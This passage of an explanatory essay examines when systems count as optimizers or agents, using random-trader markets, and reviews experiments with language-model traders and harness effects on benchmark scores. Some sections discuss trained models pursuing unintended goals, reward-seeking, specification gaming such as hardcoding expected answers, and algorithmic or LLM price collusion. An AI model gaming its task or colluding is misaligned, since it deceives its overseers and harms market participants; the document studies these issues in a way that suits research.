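A bottle cap keeps water in far more reliably than no cap, or a cap with a hole in it, but it is only a rigid object that somebody designed for that purpose. Yudkowsky's criterion handles this case, because "a rigid object of this shape" is the simpler description. Filan's other example is harder to dismiss. His liver is complicated, and without it he could not earn money, so his bank balance would be much lower, but it would be absurd to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance.

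A random buyer is like the liver. Removing the buyer with value 10 cuts the largest possible total gain in the five-unit market from 15 to 10, but that buyer doesn't aim to increase the total, just as a liver doesn't aim to make money. The no-loss constraint is more like the cap. It only keeps some bids out, but this makes a large difference to efficiency.

Filan later described failures in the other direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt had imagined people who choose an act for themselves but would have been forced into it if they had chosen otherwise. Similarly, if an equally strong chess program would take over whenever the first one failed, removing the first would change nothing, even though it was playing to win.

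Filan worried that a developer might unknowingly train a controller that performs its own optimization, then release it into situations where its goal diverges from the developer's. He wanted a definition of optimization that could be checked against the source code before anyone runs the program. In a later review of his essay, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found one.

### Returning after a disturbance

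*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) shifts attention from the result to the path a system takes. It defines an optimizing system as one that moves from any of a broad set of starting states, its basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

His first example is a program that computes the square root of two by starting with a guess and repeatedly nudging it to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the current guess with 3 while the program is running, it drifts back to 1.414. Most software would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that. The program recovers only from positive guesses, because a negative one would send it to −1.414. Builders and their materials also form an optimizing system, because the builders will replace a wall that somebody knocks down overnight. Bouncing billiard balls do not, because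 nudging one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not an optimizing system either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint uses the same definition to answer Filan. A capped bottle of water isn't an optimizing system, because the water starts inside and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and a drop that gets out doesn't return. Flint thinks the question about the liver is badly posed. A person earning money in an economy is an optimizing system, but asking which organ does the optimizing is like asking whether the planet or the star does the orbiting.

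Whether the ZI-C market meets Flint's definition depends on the ban on resale, which Gode and Sunder adopted for other reasons. Suppose instead anyone who holds a unit may sell it and anyone without one may buy.

1. A trade at no loss to either side always moves a unit from someone who values it less to someone who values it more, so it raises the total.
2. The values and costs are whole numbers from 1 to 10, all different, so each trade raises the total by at least 1.
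3. The best allocation is worth 25 more than the worst, so at most 25 trades can take place before the market stops.
4. It can stop only at the best allocation, because in any other, two people could still gain from a trade, and random prices will sooner or later let them.

All 252 allocations therefore lead to the same final allocation. If an official takes the unit from the buyer with value 10 and gives it to the seller with cost 1, the random traders will eventually undo the transfer. Without resale, the same traders cannot correct a misplaced unit, so the market is much less of an optimizing system. ZI-U traders with resale would pass units around forever.

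Flint also asks whether a tiny change can give a system a different target. Changing one number in a robot's memory may be enough, but no tiny change will do this to a ball rolling into a valley. The market resembles the robot. If the number on the card of the buyer with value 2 changes to 11, the market will deliver a unit to that buyer and leave the buyer with value 6 without one.

In another respect the market is more like a tree, Flint's example of a system with no separable engine. A tree regrows after losing a branch, but it can't be divided into a part that does the growing and a part that is grown. In a ZI-C market with resale, the traders supply the offers and don't trade at a loss, and the auction matches the offers, so convergence depends on both the traders and the auction. This fits the difficulty of dividing the credit for efficiency, since Flint's definition applies to the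 whole system and doesn't measure how much each part contributes.

The definition excludes a program that finds the optimum by solving an equation algebraically in one step, because the program has no path to disturb. The definition also doesn't require learning, so it doesn't distinguish a tree from something that could find its way in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Trying many things, or steering one

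In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) argues that "optimization" covers two different activities. A selection process tries out many candidates, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end, so failures along the way waste only time. A controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, has only one attempt, and each move affects which moves remain possible.

We can tell fairly clearly how small a target a selection process has hit, because we can count the candidates. A controller takes only one path, so we have to imagine the others. One process can also contain the other, as when a chess program steers a single game but chooses each move by examining many possible ones. Demski is unsure whether the distinction separates different kinds of things, and suggests that it may instead describe two ways of analysing the same thing.

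A ZI-C market can be analysed both as a controller and as a selection process. Without resale, each trade permanently removes two traders, so a trading period is a single path, and the market as a whole looks like a controller with no sensor for the total gain from trade. Within each trade, the auction selects among random bids, and the priority rule keeps the highest. But the rule compares prices, not allocations, and a high bid is only a rough sign of a high value.

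*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which prompted Demski's essay, uses a stricter definition, under which a system is an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. By this definition a ZI-C trader is not an optimizer, and neither is the market, because no part of it represents the total gain. Demski objects that the definition also excludes plants and perhaps guided missiles, which can pursue a target effectively without any search.

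Their definition separates a search from what the search finds. Suppose a programmer scores thousands of trading programs by profit and keeps the best. The search is an optimizer, but the winning program may not be. It might be a well-tuned random bidder, like the ones Wright and Wellman chose by simulation, which doesn't search. A program like Gjerstad and Dickhaut's would be an optimizer, because it searches the possible bids for the one with the highest estimated profit.

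A program that searches may also search for the wrong thing. If every practice market rewarded frequent trading, the winner could be a program that looks for the bid most likely to be accepted. It would score as well as one that looks for profit, and the two would differ only in a market where waiting earned more. Filan (2021) interviewed Hubinger about the possibility that a trained model optimizes for a goal other than the one its developers used to select it.

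### Does reward become the aim?

Developers often train AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high rewards more frequent. Textbooks describe this as learning to maximize reward. In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued that this description confuses the effect of training with the model's goal.

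In the algorithms he discusses, the training program uses the reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. The model does not receive the reward and enjoy it. Suppose a person presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a bin. The presses strengthen routines such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot may understand that the button changes how it behaves. But if it cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would make it care about buttons instead and leave the trash where it is.

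Turner argues that selecting models for high reward need not produce models that seek reward, just as evolution selected animals for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that always accompanies it. If the robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, the training favors seeking red objects just as strongly.

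Several replies limit the claim without refuting that step.

Whether a program has reward as its target depends on its algorithm. One that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does, and Turner grants this for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximizer. Some critics think the algorithms he had in mind are too narrow a class to tell us much about people or language models. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* accepts a narrower version of Turner's claim and, as its title suggests, attributes the aim of maximizing reward to the people who build the systems.

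Turner argued that a model early in training has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He later withdrew this argument because language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously. His test is to offer a model a choice between getting reward without finishing the task and finishing the task without reward, and see whether it chooses the reward more than 70 percent of the time across varied tasks.

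Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the wording of a task, such as writing the expected answers into a program instead of computing them. He thinks nearly all the observed misbehavior is specification gaming. A commenter on the forum copy of his essay agrees that this isn't pure reward-seeking, but warns that models determined to solve the task no matter what could be unsafe for similar reasons.

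Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* argues more neutrally that training favors a pattern of thought to the extent that the resulting behavior causes training to select it. Reward-seeking fits this description, but so does any other motive that leads to the same behavior, and which one emerges also depends on how likely each was to begin with. This position seems the most defensible. A model can earn high reward without seeking it, just as a market can be highly efficient without profit-maximizing traders, but high reward and high efficiency don't rule out those motives either.

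### Testing for an agent

A system's behavior might settle the question if the outcome doesn't. In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg compare two ways of describing the same system: as a device, with a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an agent, with a goal it pursues. They then use Bayes's rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behavior.

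Suppose a buyer with value 10 may bid any whole number from 1 to 10, and the best ask is 4. We could describe the buyer as a random device that makes each bid with probability 10 percent, or as a profit-seeker who bids 4 with probability 91 percent and each other number with probability 1 percent. If both descriptions were equally likely at first, a single bid of 7 lowers the probability that the buyer is a profit-seeker to one in eleven.

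Whether an observer judges a ZI-C trader to be an agent depends on which goals the observer considers. An agent that wants only to avoid losses, and is indifferent among all bids that do so, would bid exactly as the ZI-C program does. The observer could not distinguish the two from any amount of bidding data, so the judgment would depend on the observer's initial probabilities.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, uses an intervention to break this kind of tie. It defines agents as systems that would change their behavior if their actions affected the world differently. Suppose the exchange starts charging buyers whatever they bid, instead of the earlier of the two prices. A profit-seeking buyer who learned of this would bid less, but a ZI-C buyer would go on drawing from the same range. The ZI-C buyer responds only to the value on its card. If that value drops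 from 10 to 6, bids of 8 stop because they would lose money. Whether this makes the buyer a very slight agent depends on whether the buyer or the exchange's software compares the bid with the value.

The market fails the same test. When a price ceiling lowered efficiency in Gode and Sunder's simulation, nothing in the market adjusted to restore it. A ZI-C market with resale is an optimizing system in Flint's sense but not an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

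*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it picks at random from the available options. Suppose the goal is never to risk a loss, and prices run from 0 to 11. Knowing that a ZI-C buyer with value v pursues this goal narrows our prediction from the whole range to the prices below v, an improvement of log₂(11/v) bits. This is 2.5 bits for a buyer with value 2 and 0.14 bits for a buyer with value 10, though both run the same program. If the software blocks losing bids, the buyers can choose only prices below their values, so both score zero. Under this measure, the dispute over whether the no-loss constraint belongs to the trader or the market is a dispute over which options the trader had.

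A system can also score low because it lacks ability, even if it has an aim. In 2025 Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these two explanations for language models. They tested each skill that a task needs, estimated from the results how well the model could do on the whole task, and compared that estimate with how well it did. We would learn little about a ZI-C trader this way, because it has almost no skills that it could fail to use.

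### What random traders allow us to conclude

Random traders can produce a good outcome, so a good outcome does not prove that the parts of a system optimize. A system whose parts have no aims can also do harm. Suppose that each unit traded in the five-unit market pollutes a river and costs people downstream 8. The two trades in the hand-run ZI-C period gained the traders 14 but would do 16 in damage. Profitable trades would happen just as readily when they are harmful, because the cards do not record the damage, and inspecting the traders would reveal no bad intentions.

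With resale, such a market would resist some attempts to correct it, because the traders would reverse any reassignment of units that left a profitable trade open. But they would not get around a change in the rules. If the exchange rejected every bid below 9, only the buyer with value 10 could still buy. No ZI-C trader would look for a way around the limit, whereas people who stood to gain might arrange to trade elsewhere.

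## What do experiments show about AI models and their surroundings?

Replacing the agents while keeping the rules is much easier with AI models than with people. An experimenter can put a new model into the same auction, or keep the model and change the auction, and rerun the market as often as the budget allows. Most recent experiments use large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text and write replies to prompts. The prompt gives the rules and the trader's private value, and software turns the reply into a bid or an ask.

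### Language models in Smith's auction

Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, rebuilt the first market that Smith reported in 1962, with the same cards and the same competitive equilibrium of six trades at $2.00. All 22 traders in a market were copies of the same model, instructed to maximize profit. Each round had up to 300 turns, each given to a randomly chosen trader, and a new price counted only if it improved on the best standing price. Each market had five rounds, and each model played ten markets.

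In the table, α is Smith's measure of how far prices typically are from equilibrium. The efficiency figure for people is inferred from Smith's records of his last two periods.

| Traders | Trades, first and last round | α, first and last round | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 5, 6 | 11.8, 3.5 | 93% and 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5, 6.2 | 27.6, 11.7 | 87% on average |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4, 4.1 | 24.7, 28.1 | 70% on average |
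| GPT-5.4 | 2.6, 3.5 | 20.1, 15.6 | 53% on average |

Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, traded at prices that moved steadily towards equilibrium, and in the last round they were still three times as far from equilibrium as the students' prices.

Struski and colleagues did not run zero-intelligence traders, but the cards allow a rough comparison. If buyers and sellers were paired at random and each pair traded whenever some price suited both, the average total gain would be $5.00 out of a possible $7.50, or 67 percent. GPT-5.4 did worse than random pairing in four rounds out of five and matched it in the fifth, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as random pairing overall. A proper baseline would give ZI-C traders the same 300 turns. They would probably beat random pairing, since price priority favors buyers with high values and sellers with low costs.

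GPT-5.4 did badly because its copies rarely accepted a standing offer until the gap between the best bid and the best ask had almost closed. Instead, they improved on each other's prices one cent at a time. If the best bid is $1.00 and the best ask is $3.00, closing the gap takes 200 such steps, so a single trade takes two thirds of a round. Copies of Gemini accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they traded more.

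One trader with this habit among human traders would only miss some trades, but with 22 of them the market nearly stopped. Aldridge argues that Gode and Sunder's result assumes traders make independent errors, whereas copies of one model may all make the same error. When a random buyer bids too low, another can bid higher, but in a market of identical cautious buyers nobody does.

Struski and colleagues concede that more turns might have led to more trades. The 300-turn limit is a market rule, so GPT-5.4's low efficiency comes from both the model and that rule.

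The comparison among the three models is a true swap test because only the model changed, and efficiency ranged from 53 to 87 percent. The comparison with Smith's students is looser because the students could shout a price at any time instead of waiting for a turn, and they had no written record of every past offer. Struski and colleagues warn against concluding that smaller models trade better in general, because they did not design the experiment to test that.

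Jia and Yuan had already reported in 2024, in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, that language models failed to reach equilibrium. They used older models and an auction that matched offers differently, so comparing the two studies doesn't show whether newer models trade better.

### Who refuses the losses now?

Struski and colleagues' software let traders accept losses, so refusing them was up to the models. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), by contrast, describes an auction whose prompt tells buyers that a bid above their value is invalid. Three buyers and three sellers, all language models, each submit one price without seeing the others' prices. The software matches the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair trades halfway between its two prices.

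The software therefore enforces the no-loss constraint for buyers, as in Gode and Sunder's laboratory. If such a market turned out to be efficient, researchers would need a ZI-C baseline before crediting the models with the result. But random traders would do worse here than in 1993, because they depend on repeated tries and this auction has only one round. That leaves more room for a model that can guess what the other side will ask to improve on chance.

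*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market without an order book, in which assistant agents shop for consumers who want a meal and service agents answer for restaurants. The simulation varies how many search results the assistants see, the order in which proposals arrive and the tricks that sellers may use, such as fake credentials. Models came close to the best possible outcome when the search results were ideal, but they strongly favored the first proposal they received. A restaurant could therefore win customers by answering quickly, regardless of how much they valued its food. This bias matters only in markets where proposals arrive one after another.

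### Do language models produce bubbles?

Language models have also traded in versions of the asset markets that produced bubbles among people. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used a share that paid a dividend of 0.40 or 1.00 in each of 30 periods, while cash earned 5 percent interest. The share was worth 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.70 divided by 0.05 is 14 and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 at the end. They ran 19 markets with people and three with each of six models, using 20 copies of the model in each market.

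The table shows how far prices typically were from 14, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Traders | Typical gap |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 |
| People, average price of 19 markets | 20.7 |

The models' prices were far closer to the share's value than the people's prices were. Grok-2 produced a small bubble and a crash, GPT-3.5's price kept rising without crashing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro traded below the share's value for a while. The comparison is nearly a swap test, because the people received matching instructions and traded under the same rules. The procedures differed in minor ways. For example, the models wrote notes to their later selves, and the people answered questions about risk between rounds.

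Henning and colleagues used no random traders either. A ZI-C program that knew the value could trade only at 14, so it would beat every model in the table. The models' low figures show that they could calculate the value, or take it from the buy-back price, and stay close to it. In markets that mixed all six models, prices stayed near 14 in two of three runs, and a bubble formed in the third.

Newer models do not all behave this calmly. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 of them in a market where nobody posts bids or asks. Each of six traders forecasts the next price, and the software sets the current price at

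(average forecast + 3) / 1.05,

where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects 5 percent interest. The traders earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual prices. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is 193, so a shared mistake very nearly comes true.

Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three of the 50 periods. In an experiment published in 2008, people produced bubbles in five of six such markets. Among the language models, o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think and Qwen3-14B produced bubbles in every run, and Qwen3-32B did in 40 percent of runs. GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 or very close to it. The remaining seven models produced no bubbles, but most of their forecasts were biased.

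In this experiment, the absence of a bubble proves little about the traders. The instructions suggested that the first prices would lie between 0 and 100. Six programs that drew random forecasts from that range could never push the price above 98, so they would avoid a bubble without using any information about dividends. Saxena and colleagues compared the models with people and with perfectly rational forecasters, but not with random ones.

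In their cleanest experiment, Saxena and colleagues changed only whether Qwen3-14B wrote out intermediate reasoning before it answered. The model produced bubbles with reasoning on but not with it off. They suggest that a bubble needs a model that can extrapolate an accelerating trend but isn't capable enough to settle on the fundamental value. That would explain why both the weakest and the strongest models produced no bubbles, though the researchers inferred this pattern from models that differ in many other ways.

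### The same model in different company

Saxena and colleagues then kept the same market rules but put six different models into one market, which they ran 50 times. Only two of the six had produced bubbles when trading with copies of themselves, but about half of the mixed-market runs had a bubble. The price passed about 655, which it could not have done unless the two models that had always forecast values near 60 changed their behavior.

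In an experiment on how models adapt, each newcomer model joined five copies of Qwen3-14B. The two newcomers studied both began by forecasting the fundamental value, earned less than they could have when the copies drove the price away from it, and switched to following the trend. A perfect forecaster would have earned 1,300 per period.

| Newcomer | Newcomer's earnings per period | Earnings of each Qwen3-14B copy | Effect on price swings |
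|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 535.5 | 387.9 | Larger |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320.1 | 405.8 | Smaller |

Gemini 3 Flash wrote down predictions of the other traders' forecasts and based its own forecast on them. It earned more than its rivals, and its presence made prices more volatile. Among its own copies, it had kept the price at exactly 60 in every run, so testing it only there would have suggested that it stabilizes markets.

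In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) had eight traders, all run by GPT-4o, trade a share worth $28 through an order book. When the price started at $14, it rose towards $28 within 15 rounds, but when it started at $56, it stayed far above $28. Lopez-Lira concludes that the models corrected undervaluation better than overvaluation.

The experiment changed only the surroundings, through the starting price, but the result may reflect the chosen setup more than the model. The prompts told two of the eight traders to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic. Traders also normally started with $1,000,000 and 10,000 shares, or about $3.57 in cash for every dollar of share value. Experiments with people had already linked large amounts of cash to overpricing. Replacing the two optimists with pessimists would be an easy way to test this.

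Lopez-Lira also found that the traders followed their assigned strategies even when doing so lost them money. Much of their behavior therefore came from their prompts. His software includes simple rule-based traders for comparison, such as one that always buys, but none that trade at random.

*TradeFM* (2026) does use a zero-intelligence baseline, though its model learns order flow from order records and is not a language model. The baseline is a random trader whose order rates, sizes and prices match those in 450 million real trades. Both send orders to the same simulated exchange, which generates 2,048 sequences of 1,024 events, and the resulting prices go through the same tests. Experiments with language-model traders could copy this design, which shows how much of a realistic price series comes from the exchange and average order rates without any learning.

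### High prices without a plan

Random traders would also be useful in the debate over whether pricing algorithms collude. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated sellers that set prices with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method Wright and Wellman had used for their trading program. According to Aldridge, the sellers learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, and they sustained those prices by punishing anyone who undercut. To test for this, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to the high level.

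High prices can also result from incomplete learning. Suppose two sellers each have a unit cost of 1 and can charge either 5 or 8. Two buyers each want one unit and go to the cheaper seller, or to one seller each if the prices are equal. Each seller earns 7 if both charge 8, and 4 if both charge 5. A seller who charges 5 while the other charges 8 sells both units and earns 8, so undercutting is profitable. But if each seller tried 5 only while its rival was also charging 5, both have recorded that 5 earns 4 and that 8 earns 7. They will keep charging 8, though neither has threatened the other.

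Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that seemingly collusive prices of this kind can come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Winston Dou and colleagues found both mechanisms in simulated financial markets, as Aldridge reports. Programs colluded through threats of punishment only when prices were not too efficient and informed traders' advantage was not too large. Collusion through shared learning errors, which they call "artificial stupidity", persisted even in efficient markets. More thorough exploration might undo collusion that comes from learning errors, but not collusion that relies on threats.

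Researchers also disagree about what counts as evidence that language models collude. Agrawal and colleagues ran simulated double auctions in 2025 and found that sellers colluded more when they could message each other. Researchers have also treated high prices and repeated one-cent undercutting as signs of collusion. Struski and colleagues object that the traders in their own experiment constantly undercut by one cent, and that GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above equilibrium, in a market that had not converged. Prices above the competitive level are evidence of collusion only if traders who do not collude would reach that level.

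Random traders support the objection that a high price alone does not prove collusion. In the five-unit market where every seller has a cost of 5, the first trade between ZI-C traders takes place at 6.19 on average, well above the competitive price of 5. An investigator who looked only at the price would suspect these sellers of colluding, although they cannot remember their last offer. The finding that messages between sellers raise prices is stronger evidence of collusion, because that experiment changes whether the sellers can communicate and keeps the sellers the same.

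### Consistent choices and changed wording

Researchers have also given language models the test that Becker's random consumer helped to calibrate, which checks whether choices from different budgets contradict one another. In a study published in 2023, Yiting Chen, Tracy Xiao Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo divide 25 budgets in each of four areas: risk, time, sharing with others and food. Its choices were more consistent than those of people who faced the same kind of task.

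Passing by luck is unlikely with 25 budgets, but a very simple rule, such as always spending half the money on each good, would also pass.

Chen and colleagues then changed how they presented the budgets, either by stating the prices in a different form or by replacing the free division of money with a short list of options. The model's choices became less consistent, although the economic problem was the same. This is a true swap test of the wording, and it shows that the original score depended on both the model and the way the question was asked. The model is several generations old, so the size of the drop may not carry over to current models.

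### Many attempts and an automatic judge

Sometimes the software around a model does much more than send it a prompt. In FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, a language model writes many short programs, and an automatic evaluator runs and scores each one. The best programs go back into the prompt as examples for the next attempts. FunSearch found a set of 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, while the largest set known before had 496. In 2025, AlphaEvolve applied the same idea to longer programs, using stronger models.

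The natural baseline is the same model without the feedback, writing programs independently while the evaluator keeps the best. If one program in a thousand solves the problem, 1,000 attempts will include a solution 63 percent of the time, and 5,000 attempts more than 99 percent of the time. Without an evaluator, a program picked at random would succeed one time in a thousand. Much of the gain can therefore come from making many attempts and recognizing success, without using earlier programs to improve later ones.

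Feeding the best programs back to the model helps most when the evaluator can reward partial progress. Suppose a solution needs three separate improvements, and each appears in one attempt out of a hundred. Independent attempts need a million tries on average to produce all three at once. If the loop keeps each improvement as it appears, about 300 are enough. The loop adds little when a problem has no such steps or when the model often solves it in one attempt.

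The evidence on real problems is mixed. AlphaEvolve's developers tested a version that always started from the same initial program, and it did worse than the full system on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. This was a true swap test because the model and the evaluator stayed the same. But Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal reported in 2026 that simple baselines, including independent sampling from the model, matched or beat more elaborate evolutionary systems in mathematics, machine-learning competitions and the design of software for AI agents. For the mathematical problems, they attributed most of the performance to how experts had set up the search and written the prompt. The loop's contribution thus varies from problem to problem and cannot be inferred from a record result alone.

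### One model, two scores

The software around a model, called its harness, can change the model's score even if it contains no evaluator. A clear recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based puzzle games whose goals and rules players must work out by acting. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for the model in two harnesses.

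ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model chooses which notes to carry from one step to the next. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between steps and uses compaction, OpenAI's method of summarizing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
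| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

People usually quote the best score in each column, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, but those scores come from different levels of reasoning effort. Each row is a swap test because only the harness changes within it.

The table shows that credit is hard to divide between the harness and reasoning effort, because the effect of each depends on the other. Going from no reasoning effort to the maximum adds 27.5 points under the Standard harness but only 1.9 under the Provider Adapter. Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter adds 61.5 points without reasoning effort and 35.9 at maximum effort. Averaging over the two orders in which these changes can be made attributes 48.7 of the 63.4 points gained to the harness and 14.7 to reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s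 AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the same point by noting that Astra without reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. However, scores near 100 percent leave almost no room for more reasoning to help, so reasoning effort might matter more under the Provider Adapter in harder games.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had explained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) how a harness could matter this much. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent,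 and it needed only a sixth as much output. OpenAI sells this model and recommends these settings to its customers, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra also suggest that the harness has a large effect.

Both companies changed two settings together, so their scores do not show whether the retained reasoning or the compaction did more.

The gap shows that Astra could score higher than 62.7 percent. The harness contains no rules of the games and does not search for good moves, so the gap does not show that it solved the puzzles. The harness preserved conclusions that the model had reached. With the same two settings, Sol reached only 38.3 percent, though on a different set of games, so preserving conclusions helps some models more than others. Simon counted a person's long-term memory as part of the surroundings. By his definition, the harness gets credit for storing the conclusions, although the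 model reached them.

A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, and TNW admits that it reported this without a caveat. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, so the models were not tested under the same conditions. With the Standard harness for both, the difference falls from 92.1 points to 54.9. Sol would also have to be tested in the Provider Adapter on the same games to find out how much the improvement from Sol to Astra depends on the harness.

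ARC Prize now reports both scores. The Standard score compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed under them. The Provider Adapter score is a better guide to what customers of OpenAI's own service will get. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness that let it write and run code, and the model built maze solvers and simulators for individual games. The people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad, so ARC Prize treats the results from this harness as the joint performance of the model and its tools.
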